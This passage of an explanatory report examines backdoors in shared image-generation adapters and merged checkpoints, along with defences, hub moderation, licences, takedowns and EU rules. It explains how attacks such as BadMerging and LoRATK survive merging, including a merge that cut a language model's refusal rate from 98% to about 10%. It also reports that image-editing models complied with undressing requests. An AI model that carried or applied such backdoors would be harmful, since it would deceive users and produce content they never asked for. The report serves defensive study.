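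With an ordinary backdoor, as the weight λ of the attacker's model in a merge rises from 0 to 1, the merged model's internal representation of a triggered picture moves fairly smoothly from what the picture really shows to the attacker's label. It reaches the label only near λ = 1, so the backdoor fails in a merge at λ = 0.3. BadMerging uses a trigger pattern that already misleads the clean pre-trained model, so the path starts and ends in the region of the attacker's label. Training then pushes the points in between into the same region. The attacker doesn't need to know λ or the other models.

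Zhang, Chi and colleagues report success rates above 90%. The attack could also affect a task that someone else had contributed. In one example, the attacker supplies a model for everyday objects, and the merged model classifies a speed-limit sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign.

### What happened when researchers averaged image generators

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in diffusion models in *DiffSafeMerge*. Their models are far simpler than those on the hubs. They are unconditional, meaning they take no prompt and only generate pictures like their training data, which is either tiny photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) or celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ). The trigger is a pattern in the starting noise rather than a word, and the target is one fixed picture, of a hat or a cat. The models have no text encoder or cross-attention, the parts that most attacks on text-to-image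 models use.

The researchers tested four kinds of backdoor attack by averaging pairs of models 50/50. In some pairs only one model had a backdoor, and in others both did. Of 14 such merges, 10 never produced the target. The attack still worked 48% to 100% of the time in three others, and 0.2% of the time in the last.

The three backdoors that stayed strong after merging all came from BadMerging, which the researchers had adapted for these generators. In the ten merges that used other attacks, the backdoor vanished nine times and was left at 0.2% once. For this type of model, then, one equal average usually removes ordinary backdoors but usually fails to remove those designed to survive merging.

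Users would probably have discarded the two object-picture merges that kept the backdoor, because their ordinary pictures were terrible, with an FID of about 430, against 46 to 49 for the other plain merges of such models. Among the merges that kept the backdoor, only the merge of face models, which kept 48%, made ordinary pictures about as good as those from merges without a surviving backdoor.

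Zhang, Guo and colleagues also tried running both models at every step and blending their outputs, without making a new file. When both models had a backdoor, one of the two hidden targets appeared in 54% to 100% of triggered images in all seven pairs, including four in which plain averaging had left none. Blending outputs leaves each model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't dilute the planted changes. Running adapters separately, suggested earlier as a possible way to stop *LoRango*, may keep two halves of a backdoor apart, but it doesn't weaken a backdoor that is complete in one file.

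### When the planted changes don't overlap

In language models, a backdoor can avoid dilution in a merge without being specially trained to resist it. LoRATK, an attack on shared adapters, puts the hidden behaviour only in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. Many ordinary adapters change only the attention layers, so merging the two files applies their changes to different matrices.

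*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a new test of this attack. After the merge, one model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its accuracy on the benign adapter's task changed by about one percentage point or less. The same test on a second model shows little, because that model refused at most 2% of the requests even before the merge.

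LoRATK didn't carry over easily to images. When Chen and colleagues adapted it to image adapters, it produced the logo in 4.27% of images and the other three targets in none. They were testing a rival method on a task it wasn't designed for, so another team might do better. If one of the merged files changes parts of the network that no other file changes, a user should expect the merge to preserve those changes in full.

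A merge can also create a backdoor that none of its parents shows alone, as LoRango does when a user loads two adapters together. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack in which several models that appear harmless merge into a backdoored one. MergeBackdoor is limited in practice because the attacker must control every model in the merge, but testing the parents separately would not reveal it.

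### Weakening a backdoor while merging

Since averaging removes some backdoors, other researchers have used merging as a defense. Arora and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024. Later methods are designed to select which changes to keep, so that the merge preserves what the parent models learned.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six image classifiers, two of them backdoored. With the most accurate existing merging method, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two backdoored models' tasks. It also became more successful on tasks whose own models were clean, which the researchers call backdoor transfer. The same can happen with image adapters, as the table of merged adapters shows. The phishing trigger also worked when used with the clean adapter's activation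 word.

Defense-Aware Merging looks for weights that react strongly to small artificial changes to the input, on the assumption that a backdoor makes weights sensitive. Two masks mark these weights and those on which the tasks interfere, and the method resets them all to their pre-trained values. This lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. An attack that succeeded 70% of the time would therefore still succeed at least 60% of the time. The method also needs the model's predicted labels, which an image generator doesn't produce.

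Another approach treats the backdoor as a direction in weight space. The difference in weights between a model trained with the poison and one trained without it would be a backdoor vector. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pawlak and colleagues that subtracts such a vector from the merge. The hard part is estimating the vector, because a user who downloads a file doesn't have a clean version to compare it with.

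DiffSafeMerge needs neither labels nor a clean twin, but it does need a trusted reference and a few clean pictures. It divides each parent's denoising network into blocks and gives every block a risk score. The program builds the merge with and without one block's changes and runs both versions on clean noisy pictures. It then repeats the comparison on pictures with four kinds of disturbance, such as extra noise or a patch. It does all this at merge ratios of 25%, 50% and 75%. Without the steps that average and rescale the numbers, the score is

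risk = A × S × (1 − U).

A measures how much the block's effect grows under disturbance, S measures whether the extra effect points in the same direction at different merge ratios, and U measures how much ordinary pictures worsen without the block. A block scores high if its effect grows strongly and consistently on strange inputs and it contributes little to normal ones. When one parent looks much worse than the others, all its blocks get a minimum score.

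The program then shrinks the suspicious changes. A block with merge weight α and final score a, between 0 and 1, gets the weight

c = α(1 − ηa),

where η is the strength of the treatment. With α = 0.5, a = 0.8 and η = 1, the weight falls to 0.1. In the earlier example, the planted change of 0.10 would put the merged weight at 0.51 instead of 0.55. The missing share goes back to the reference and not to the other parent, which might also have a backdoor. The program tries several values of η and keeps the largest one that raises the error on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

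None of the 14 treated merges produced the target in any of three runs. For each target, that was none of 3,072 triggered object pictures and none of 768 faces, so the true rates are probably below 0.13% for objects and 0.5% for faces. The loss of quality varied a great deal. The table compares the untreated average with the treated merge in one run, and a lower FID means better ordinary pictures.

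| Merge | Attack | Target, plain average | FID, plain average | FID, DiffSafeMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, one parent backdoored | BadMerging | 100% | 429.4 | 50.1 |
| Objects, both backdoored | BadMerging | 100% | 434.3 | 59.8 |
| Faces, both backdoored | BadMerging | 48% | 141.4 | 141.7 |
| Faces, one backdoored | BadMerging | 0% | 165.7 | 187.9 |
| Faces, one backdoored | BadDiffusion | 0% | 93.2 | 63.8 |
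| Faces, one backdoored | VillanDiffusion | 0% | 248.4 | 339.8 |

In the last row, the treatment made the pictures much worse, though averaging had already removed the backdoor. The person doing the merge can't know this in advance.

There is less evidence for the method than "14 out of 14" suggests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues chose its settings on two of the three serious cases, the two object-picture merges with BadMerging. Only the third, the face merge that kept 48%, tested the method on a strong surviving backdoor that hadn't been used to choose the settings. The settings also matter a lot. On one of the two merges used to choose them, using 16 clean pictures instead of 8 brought the backdoor back to 100%, as did leaving out two of the four disturbances.

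Simpler treatments worked just as well on that case. Shrinking every block by the same amount also removed the backdoor and gave slightly better pictures, as did using the reference alone. The researchers point out that the reference alone discards everything the parents learned. Their quality measure can't detect this loss because the reference was already good at drawing the same kind of picture. For someone merging checkpoints to combine two drawing styles, the main drawback of any shrinkage would be lost style, which the experiments don't measure. The method is promising but too unproven to rely on until someone tests it on text-to-image models.

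### Steps for a safer merge

The user should first get the family's original checkpoint, called the reference, from its developer and record its hash. A plain average doesn't need the reference, but several checks do. A program can subtract the reference's weights from each parent's to find what that parent changed and which blocks it changed most. The reference also gives the user a baseline for comparing pictures.

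Each parent should then go through the single-file tests before the merge, at both full strength and the planned strength. A backdoor that fires in most images at strength 1 may show up in one image out of fifty at 0.5, so it is easier to find at full strength. The finding still matters if a later user merges the new file into something else.

The record of the merge should let someone else produce the same file. On Civitai, the maker has to put the list of parents in the description. The list also determines which licence terms the new file inherits. Chen and colleagues want hubs to trace the ancestry of remixed models, which would be easier if makers supplied it. For a merge by the studio with the ink-drawing adapter, the record might look like this, with every detail invented:

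| Entry | What the studio writes down |
|---|---|
| Reference | Original Illustrious checkpoint, full SHA-256 |
| Parent 1 | Community checkpoint "Saltmarsh", version 3, full SHA-256, weight 0.5 |
| Parent 2 | Community checkpoint "Paperlight", version 1, full SHA-256, weight 0.5 |
| Adapter | "Inkwash Harbour", version 2, 5be0…a71c, strength 0.8 |
| Order | Average the checkpoints, then add the adapter |
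| Program and precision | Name and version of the merging program, 16-bit weights |
| Result | Full SHA-256 of the new file |

The order of merging affects the result. If the studio adds the adapter after averaging the checkpoints, the adapter stays at strength 0.8. If the studio fuses it into "Saltmarsh" first and then averages, its strength in the final file drops to 0.4. A record that listed the ingredients but not the order would leave the adapter's strength uncertain by a factor of two.

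The studio should also keep the parent files so that it can subtract the adapter's changes or rebuild the merged file without them if someone later reports the adapter.

The new file needs its own tests, because a backdoor may appear in the merge even if every parent tested clean. The studio should reuse the earlier prompts and seeds and add prompts with each parent's activation words, separately and combined. It should test the merge at the precision it will publish. If the merge produces something that none of its parents produced, the studio can rebuild it with one ingredient left out each time. For two checkpoints and an adapter, this takes three more files, and the unwanted picture should disappear from at least one of them.

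## What hub rules, licences and takedowns can catch

When the studio uploads its merge, the hub's moderators judge it mainly by its title, description, tags and preview images, and later by any complaints from users. They rarely generate pictures with a new file, and both hubs that the PoisonLoRA team tried accepted the poisoned adapters it uploaded privately.

### What moderators can see

Preview pictures are the easiest part of a page to check automatically. Civitai gives every image one of five ratings, from PG for harmless pictures to XXX for overtly sexual or disturbing ones. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) compares these ratings with an OpenAI classifier on 4,704 of the site's bounties, which are paid requests for a model or picture. They agreed on whether a bounty's example pictures were explicit in 77% of cases, or 84%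 if R, the middle rating, counted as harmless. Civitai was stricter than the classifier. A hub with such tools should notice most explicit previews, but it can't rate pictures that the uploader never made.

Moderators can find even more by searching tags and descriptions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 public models for making pictures of identifiable people, mostly by searching for Civitai's "Celebrity" tag. People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Many pages had wording that suggested sexual use, although Civitai's terms already prohibited sexual images of real people. Moderators could have run the same search, so a lack of detection tools doesn't explain why the models stayed up.

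A backdoored adapter has no such words on its page, so finding one depends on reports from users. Hugging Face relies on reports at least in part. When Transformer asked about models of celebrities for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025), the company's head of communications said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. The company then removed some, but not all, of the models the reporters had sent it.

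Someone who reports a backdoor has to make it easy to reproduce, because a moderator who types a different prompt won't trigger it. The report should give the file's hash, the base model, the strength, any other adapters, the full prompt, the seed, and what the same prompt produces without the file. Ten triggered pictures that all show the target are much better evidence than one. If a picture appears to show a child in a sexual situation, the user should stop generating and contact the police or a national hotline instead of attaching it to the report.

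### What Civitai and Hugging Face prohibit

Civitai tightened its rules twice in the spring of 2025, both times under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports the first change, a ban on depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also stopped its users from earning money with pictures of real people and made such pictures harder to find. In May it announced, "Real-person likeness content is no longer permitted on Civitai," and gave new laws as one reason. The ban covers harmless portraits as well as explicit ones. Explicit pictures of invented adults are still allowed, with a rating.

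Hugging Face's content policy is narrower. It prohibits sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, as quoted in a letter Senator Margaret Hassan sent the company for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). An adapter that draws a politician making a speech would break Civitai's rule but not Hugging Face's.

These rules concern what a model depicts, not whether its page describes the model honestly. Among the targets in published attacks, a politician's face triggered by the phrase "young people" breaks Civitai's ban, but an explicit picture of an invented adult breaks neither of the rules above. A Nike logo triggered by "sportswear" doesn't break them either, although it is just as much a backdoor. A hub may remove any file from its own servers, so a moderator with convincing evidence could still act, but the person who reports a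 logo can't point to a rule that plainly bans it.

### How well the hubs enforce their rules

Civitai banned bounties for pictures of real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned such pictures across the site. Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 bounties that were public between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 requests for real people, 289 of them for women. Of these, 24 were explicit. The requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper.

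The researchers also checked for a notice that Civitai attaches to some of these pages. The notice says that only work-safe, non-commercial pictures of the person are acceptable and explains how the person can ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the harmless requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones, where it matters most. Ten of the 24 explicit requests lacked it, so the true share without a notice could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Most of the data predate the bounty ban and all predate the ban of May 2025, so they can't show how well Civitai enforces its present rule.

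Indirect evidence suggests that Civitai enforced the later ban. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute expected Civitai to remove all 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Soon afterwards, users had copied more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They would have had little reason to do so if the originals had not been at risk of removal.

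The most detailed test of Hugging Face covers Spaces, the demos that let visitors run a model in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes an audit by the research group AI Forensics. On 25 June 2026, the group collected nearly 500 of the most-liked Spaces across 14 kinds of generation and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for forbidden content, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The language model may have missed checks made outside the code, such as in a service that the Space calls. The group also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did so.

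The group also ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week. They were not advertised for sexual use and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones involved a minor. A company that opens an image generator to the public should expect similar requests, and a forbidden picture made with a secret trigger string would be hard to notice among them.

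Hugging Face has reportedly argued that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. Hassan asked it to explain the obstacles by 20 August 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' web page for the project, describes a prototype from 5 August that automatically tests Spaces and lists those that can make intimate images of a person without their consent. The group regards the prototype as proof that automatic detection is feasible.

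The prototype is a behavioural test that a hub could run on every demo it hosts, though no hub is known to do this. But it checks only for capabilities that a demo shows on request, so it would pass a demo whose adapter makes explicit images only when given a secret string. Nobody has published a comparable test for the files that people download and run at home.

### What the licences say

A base model's licence sets conditions for everyone who uses or builds on the model. The table compares three licences that cover many community files, along with the permissions that uploaders set on Civitai.

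| Terms | Prohibited | Later users | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | A list of uses, including illegal acts, harm to minors and harassment | Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the restrictions | The copyright holders, and sharers against those they shared with |
| Stability AI Community License (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | Commercial use above $1 million in yearly revenue without a separate licence, and whatever the company's use policy bans | Every copy must come with the licence | Stability AI |
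| FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License | Commercial use of the model, and unlawful content such as intimate images without consent | Modified versions remain under the same licence | Black Forest Labs |
| Civitai permissions | Whatever the uploader chooses, such as selling pictures or sharing merges | The uploader decides whether merges may have different permissions | The uploader, and Civitai by removing pages |

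SDXL has nearly the same licence as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neither licence bans explicit images of adults, so a backdoor that produced them would break the licence only if the use was illegal or fell under another prohibited use, such as harassment. Stability AI, the company behind the later Stable Diffusion models, has prohibited sexually explicit output in its use policy since 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove the company's core models from Civitai's own generator on 30 July. A backdoor that produces explicit images of adults could therefore breach the licence of an adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not that of an adapter for version 1.5.

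The FLUX.1 [dev] licence also requires people who run the model to filter out unlawful content or review the pictures by hand. This is the only condition here that requires anything like a check, but it doesn't apply to the uploader of an adapter, and a filter that inspects pictures wouldn't show which file caused them.

All three licences supply the model "as is", without a guarantee that it works or is safe, and limit what a user can claim for damage. Users are no better protected when an uploader adopts the same terms. In most countries such a clause wouldn't excuse deliberate deception, but the victim would have to find the uploader, who may be anonymous, and prove that the hidden behaviour was deliberate. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights computed by a training program. If it doesn't, the licensor has to rely on a contract with each user, and someone who got the file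 from an archive may never have agreed to one.

The licence clauses most useful against a backdoor are those that require people to disclose changes. Open RAIL-M requires people who modify files to mark them as changed, and the Stability AI licence also requires them to state how they changed the model. An uploader who planted a trigger but described the file only as a drawing style has failed to disclose a change, as the Stability AI licence requires. A hub could remove the file for that omission without proving the uploader's intent.

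Licences don't help anyone notice a backdoor's trigger, and they begin to matter only after a test has found a problem. A licence is a text published alongside the weights, and no program checks the weights against it. The attacker accepts the same terms as everyone else, and the choice of licence has no effect on the images a backdoored adapter generates.

### A merge of three parents with different terms

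The licences of the parent checkpoints also decide what the maker of a merge may do with it. Programs can average only checkpoints of the same design, so the files in most merges share a base licence, and their terms differ only in the permissions set by uploaders. FLUX is an exception because FLUX.1 [dev] and its faster relative FLUX.1 [schnell] are similar enough to average, but Black Forest Labs released only FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that allows commercial use.

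Suppose the studio averages a [schnell] checkpoint with someone's fine-tune of [dev], then adds a fictional adapter called "Lanternquay". On Civitai, the adapter's maker allowed people to share merges, asked for credit, forbade sales and required merges to keep the same permissions.

| | FLUX.1 [schnell] checkpoint | Fine-tune of FLUX.1 [dev] | "Lanternquay" adapter | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
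| Share the merge | Yes | Yes, with the licence attached | Yes | Yes, with the licence attached |
| Sell the file or rent access to it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sell pictures | Yes | Yes, with limits | No | No |
| Credit | Keep the notices | Keep the notices | Name the maker | All of these |

The merged file gets the strictest entry in each row. Dropping the adapter would, in principle, let the studio sell its pictures. Black Forest Labs lets people sell pictures made with FLUX.1 [dev] but not use the model itself in a business, a distinction that is hard for a commercial studio to observe. Replacing the [dev] fine-tune would change almost nothing, because the adapter's maker has also ruled out sales. If that maker had forbidden sharing merges too, the studio could keep the merged file for itself but not publish it. If the licences of two parent models required contradictory terms, the studio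 could not lawfully publish the merge at all.

A user can tell which licence terms apply to a merge only if its maker lists the parent models. The merged weights show no trace of those terms, and an uploader who doesn't mention the [dev] parent can present the merge as free for commercial use. A company that then builds a product on the file takes on a legal problem as well as any hidden trigger. The merge record that the studio keeps for safety reasons covers both safety and licensing if it also notes each parent's terms on the day of download, since uploaders can change their permissions later.

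### What a takedown removes

Suppose a user proves that version 2 of "Inkwash Harbour", the studio's ink-drawing adapter, has a hidden trigger, and Civitai removes it. New visitors can no longer download the file there, but copies remain on users' computers, in the Hugging Face repository where the studio first found it and on any other hub that copied it. Projects that download the file from those places still get it.

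For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads between 27 January and 8 March 2026 from a section of the message board 4chan where people ask for explicit pictures, mostly of real people. The threads and the guides linked from them led to 4,216 models that were still available. Their publishers described 1,451 of these as explicit, and 98.7% of that group were on a single archive, which the researchers leave unnamed to avoid sending people there.

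On the archive, 99.6% of the models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Of these, 63.0% had been deleted from their original hub at least once, but people could still download them through other links. If the 63.0% refers to the explicit models, as the context suggests, that is about 900 files.

Cui and colleagues started from links that still worked, on an archive that exists to keep removed models. Models that vanished for good couldn't enter the count, so the figure doesn't mean that 63% of deleted models survive. Uploaders may also have deleted some of the models themselves. The figure does show that hundreds of files people wanted were still easy to get after deletion from the original hub. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should put more effort into stopping harmful models before publication.

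It is less certain that a backdoored adapter would survive as well. People archived the explicit models because they wanted them, whereas few would knowingly preserve a style adapter with a planted logo. But people also archive files in bulk, without knowing which ones have a hidden trigger. Most of the 942 Hugging Face repositories that Wang and colleagues linked to such an archive had no model card, so a removed adapter could end up there without the warning that led to its removal.

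Searching Civitai for the archived copy's hash wouldn't help either, because removing the file also removed the page that could have carried a warning. A hub could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of removed files' hashes with a reason for each removal, much as software makers publish notices about unsafe versions. Exact copies would then be easy to recognise anywhere.

Merged descendants would not be on such a list, because a merge has a new hash. Civitai has no field for the names of a merge's parents, so its staff couldn't find the descendants of "Inkwash Harbour". Hugging Face could search model cards, but would find only the merges whose uploaders had named the adapter as a parent. Someone who fused the adapter into a checkpoint at full strength has the whole backdoor in that file, and no one will tell them. The studio can at least search its own merge records.

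Users therefore have to look for removals themselves. Checking once a month whether the recorded page for each file in use still exists takes a few minutes, and a company with hundreds of files can use a short script. A missing page proves little, since uploaders withdraw files for many reasons, but it is a good occasion to repeat the tests.

### Editing an adapter instead of deleting it

Deleting a mostly useful file also removes its legitimate uses. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hubs instead edit adapters before publication so that they can't draw certain things. The method is meant for cases where someone shares an adapter of their own face or product and a stranger uses it to make sexual or violent pictures, rather than for backdoors. The owner tells the hub which concepts to block, and the hub changes the weights without using any training pictures.

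The edit works on the cross-attention matrices, where words enter the picture. Let W be one of the base model's matrices, ΔW the adapter's original change to it and ΔŴ the edited change. Let c_t be the text vector of the forbidden word, such as "nude", and c the vector of a word with the opposite meaning, or of an empty prompt if there is none. The program adjusts ΔŴ to make this sum small:

‖(W + αΔŴ)c_t − (W + αΔW)c‖² + η‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖².

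The first term makes the forbidden word produce the response that the harmless word previously produced. The second keeps the edited adapter close to the original, and η sets how strongly. A language model supplies five synonyms and five opposites so that the block also covers words like "naked". At each of ten steps, the program shifts the weights slightly in the worst direction it can find before correcting them, which extends the block to words close to the forbidden one. Finally, it compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

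This is almost PoisonLoRA's task injection run backwards, on the same matrices.

An edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory, so one card would need about 16 days for 100,000 adapters. Civitai reportedly trained 868,069 adapters in one month. Keeping up with that would take about five cards running all the time, which any large hub could afford.

The tests used two style adapters and two subject adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community checkpoints built on it, with 500 pictures for each combination. On prompts that asked for nudity, the original style adapters scored between 0.28 and 0.74 on a nudity classifier, and the edited versions scored between 0.02 and 0.13. Many of the remaining detections were false alarms. Ordinary pictures changed little. In nine of the 12 combinations, the FID between the edited and original adapters was lower than the FID from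 changing only the random seed.

Users could try to undo the block by adding other adapters, and there is limited evidence on whether this works. LoRAShield tested five such additions. With an adapter that adjusts clothing, the score was 0.70 for the unedited file and 0.08 for the edited one, so the block held. With the other four, the unedited file scored only 0.06 to 0.22, which left little for the block to prevent. The block also held when users lowered the adapter's strength, down to about 0.4.

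LoRAShield assumes that the person misusing the adapter has only the edited copy. That is reasonable if the hub edits the file before anyone can download it. If the hub edits it after a complaint, people can fetch the original from an archive, just as they can after a deletion. Editing also changes the file's hash, so a user who recorded the original hash couldn't tell the hub's repair from tampering unless the hub published both hashes.

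Editing could remove a backdoor only if the hub knew the trigger. The second harbour adapter from the earlier example adds (0.24, −0.12) for "sportswear", a word its page doesn't mention. Blocking "nude" wouldn't change that response, but blocking "sportswear" would bring it close to (0, 0) and barely change the response to "inkharbour". A hub could in principle edit out the suspicious words from Liu and Zhang's dictionary scan one by one, using perhaps a minute of computing per file, but nobody has tested this. It would also fail against attacks that work elsewhere in the generator, such as MasqLoRA, which redirects its trigger in the text encoder, or LoRango, which has no trigger word.

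### The EU ban on tools for intimate images

The European Parliament has approved a ban on certain AI systems that can create sexual images. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI Act, and is set to apply from 2 December 2026. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers AI systems on the EU market that are designed to create sexual images of children, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such images. It applies to the companies that develop these systems and to people who use them for this purpose. When Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote, after the Parliament's final vote on 16 June, the package still needed formal adoption by the Council of the EU.

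Whether the ban applies to a hub depends on what the hub does. The AI Act regulates systems, and a model becomes part of one once someone adds something like a user interface. A generator that a hub runs on its own website is clearly a system. So is a Space, although it is less clear whether the person who built it or Hugging Face, which runs it, is responsible. A LoRA adapter that someone downloads and uses at home is probably not a system by itself. The ban might therefore not cover offering the file, even if it was made for undressing people, but it would cover using it for that purpose. Regulators and courts have yet to settle these points.

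Other EU rules cover the gap only partly. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to act on the reports, which helps once someone has recognised a file as illegal. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise producing and publishing manipulated sexual images of a person without consent, but it covers the images, not the files used to make them. Outside the EU, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) found that neither the United States nor Britain explicitly banned distributing such tools, though Britain had passed a ban that was not yet in effect.

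The ban would not cover most published backdoors. A hidden logo, a phishing link or a gory picture isn't an intimate image, and an explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't involve a person who could have consented. The ban matters most to a company that runs a generator for customers in the EU and lets them bring adapters from hubs. If a secret string makes one of those adapters produce intimate images of a real person, the company will have to show that its safeguards were reasonable. A policy page and a clean malware scan would be weak evidence of that. A dated record of the tests it ran on the adapter, with the base model and strength it actually used, would be stronger.
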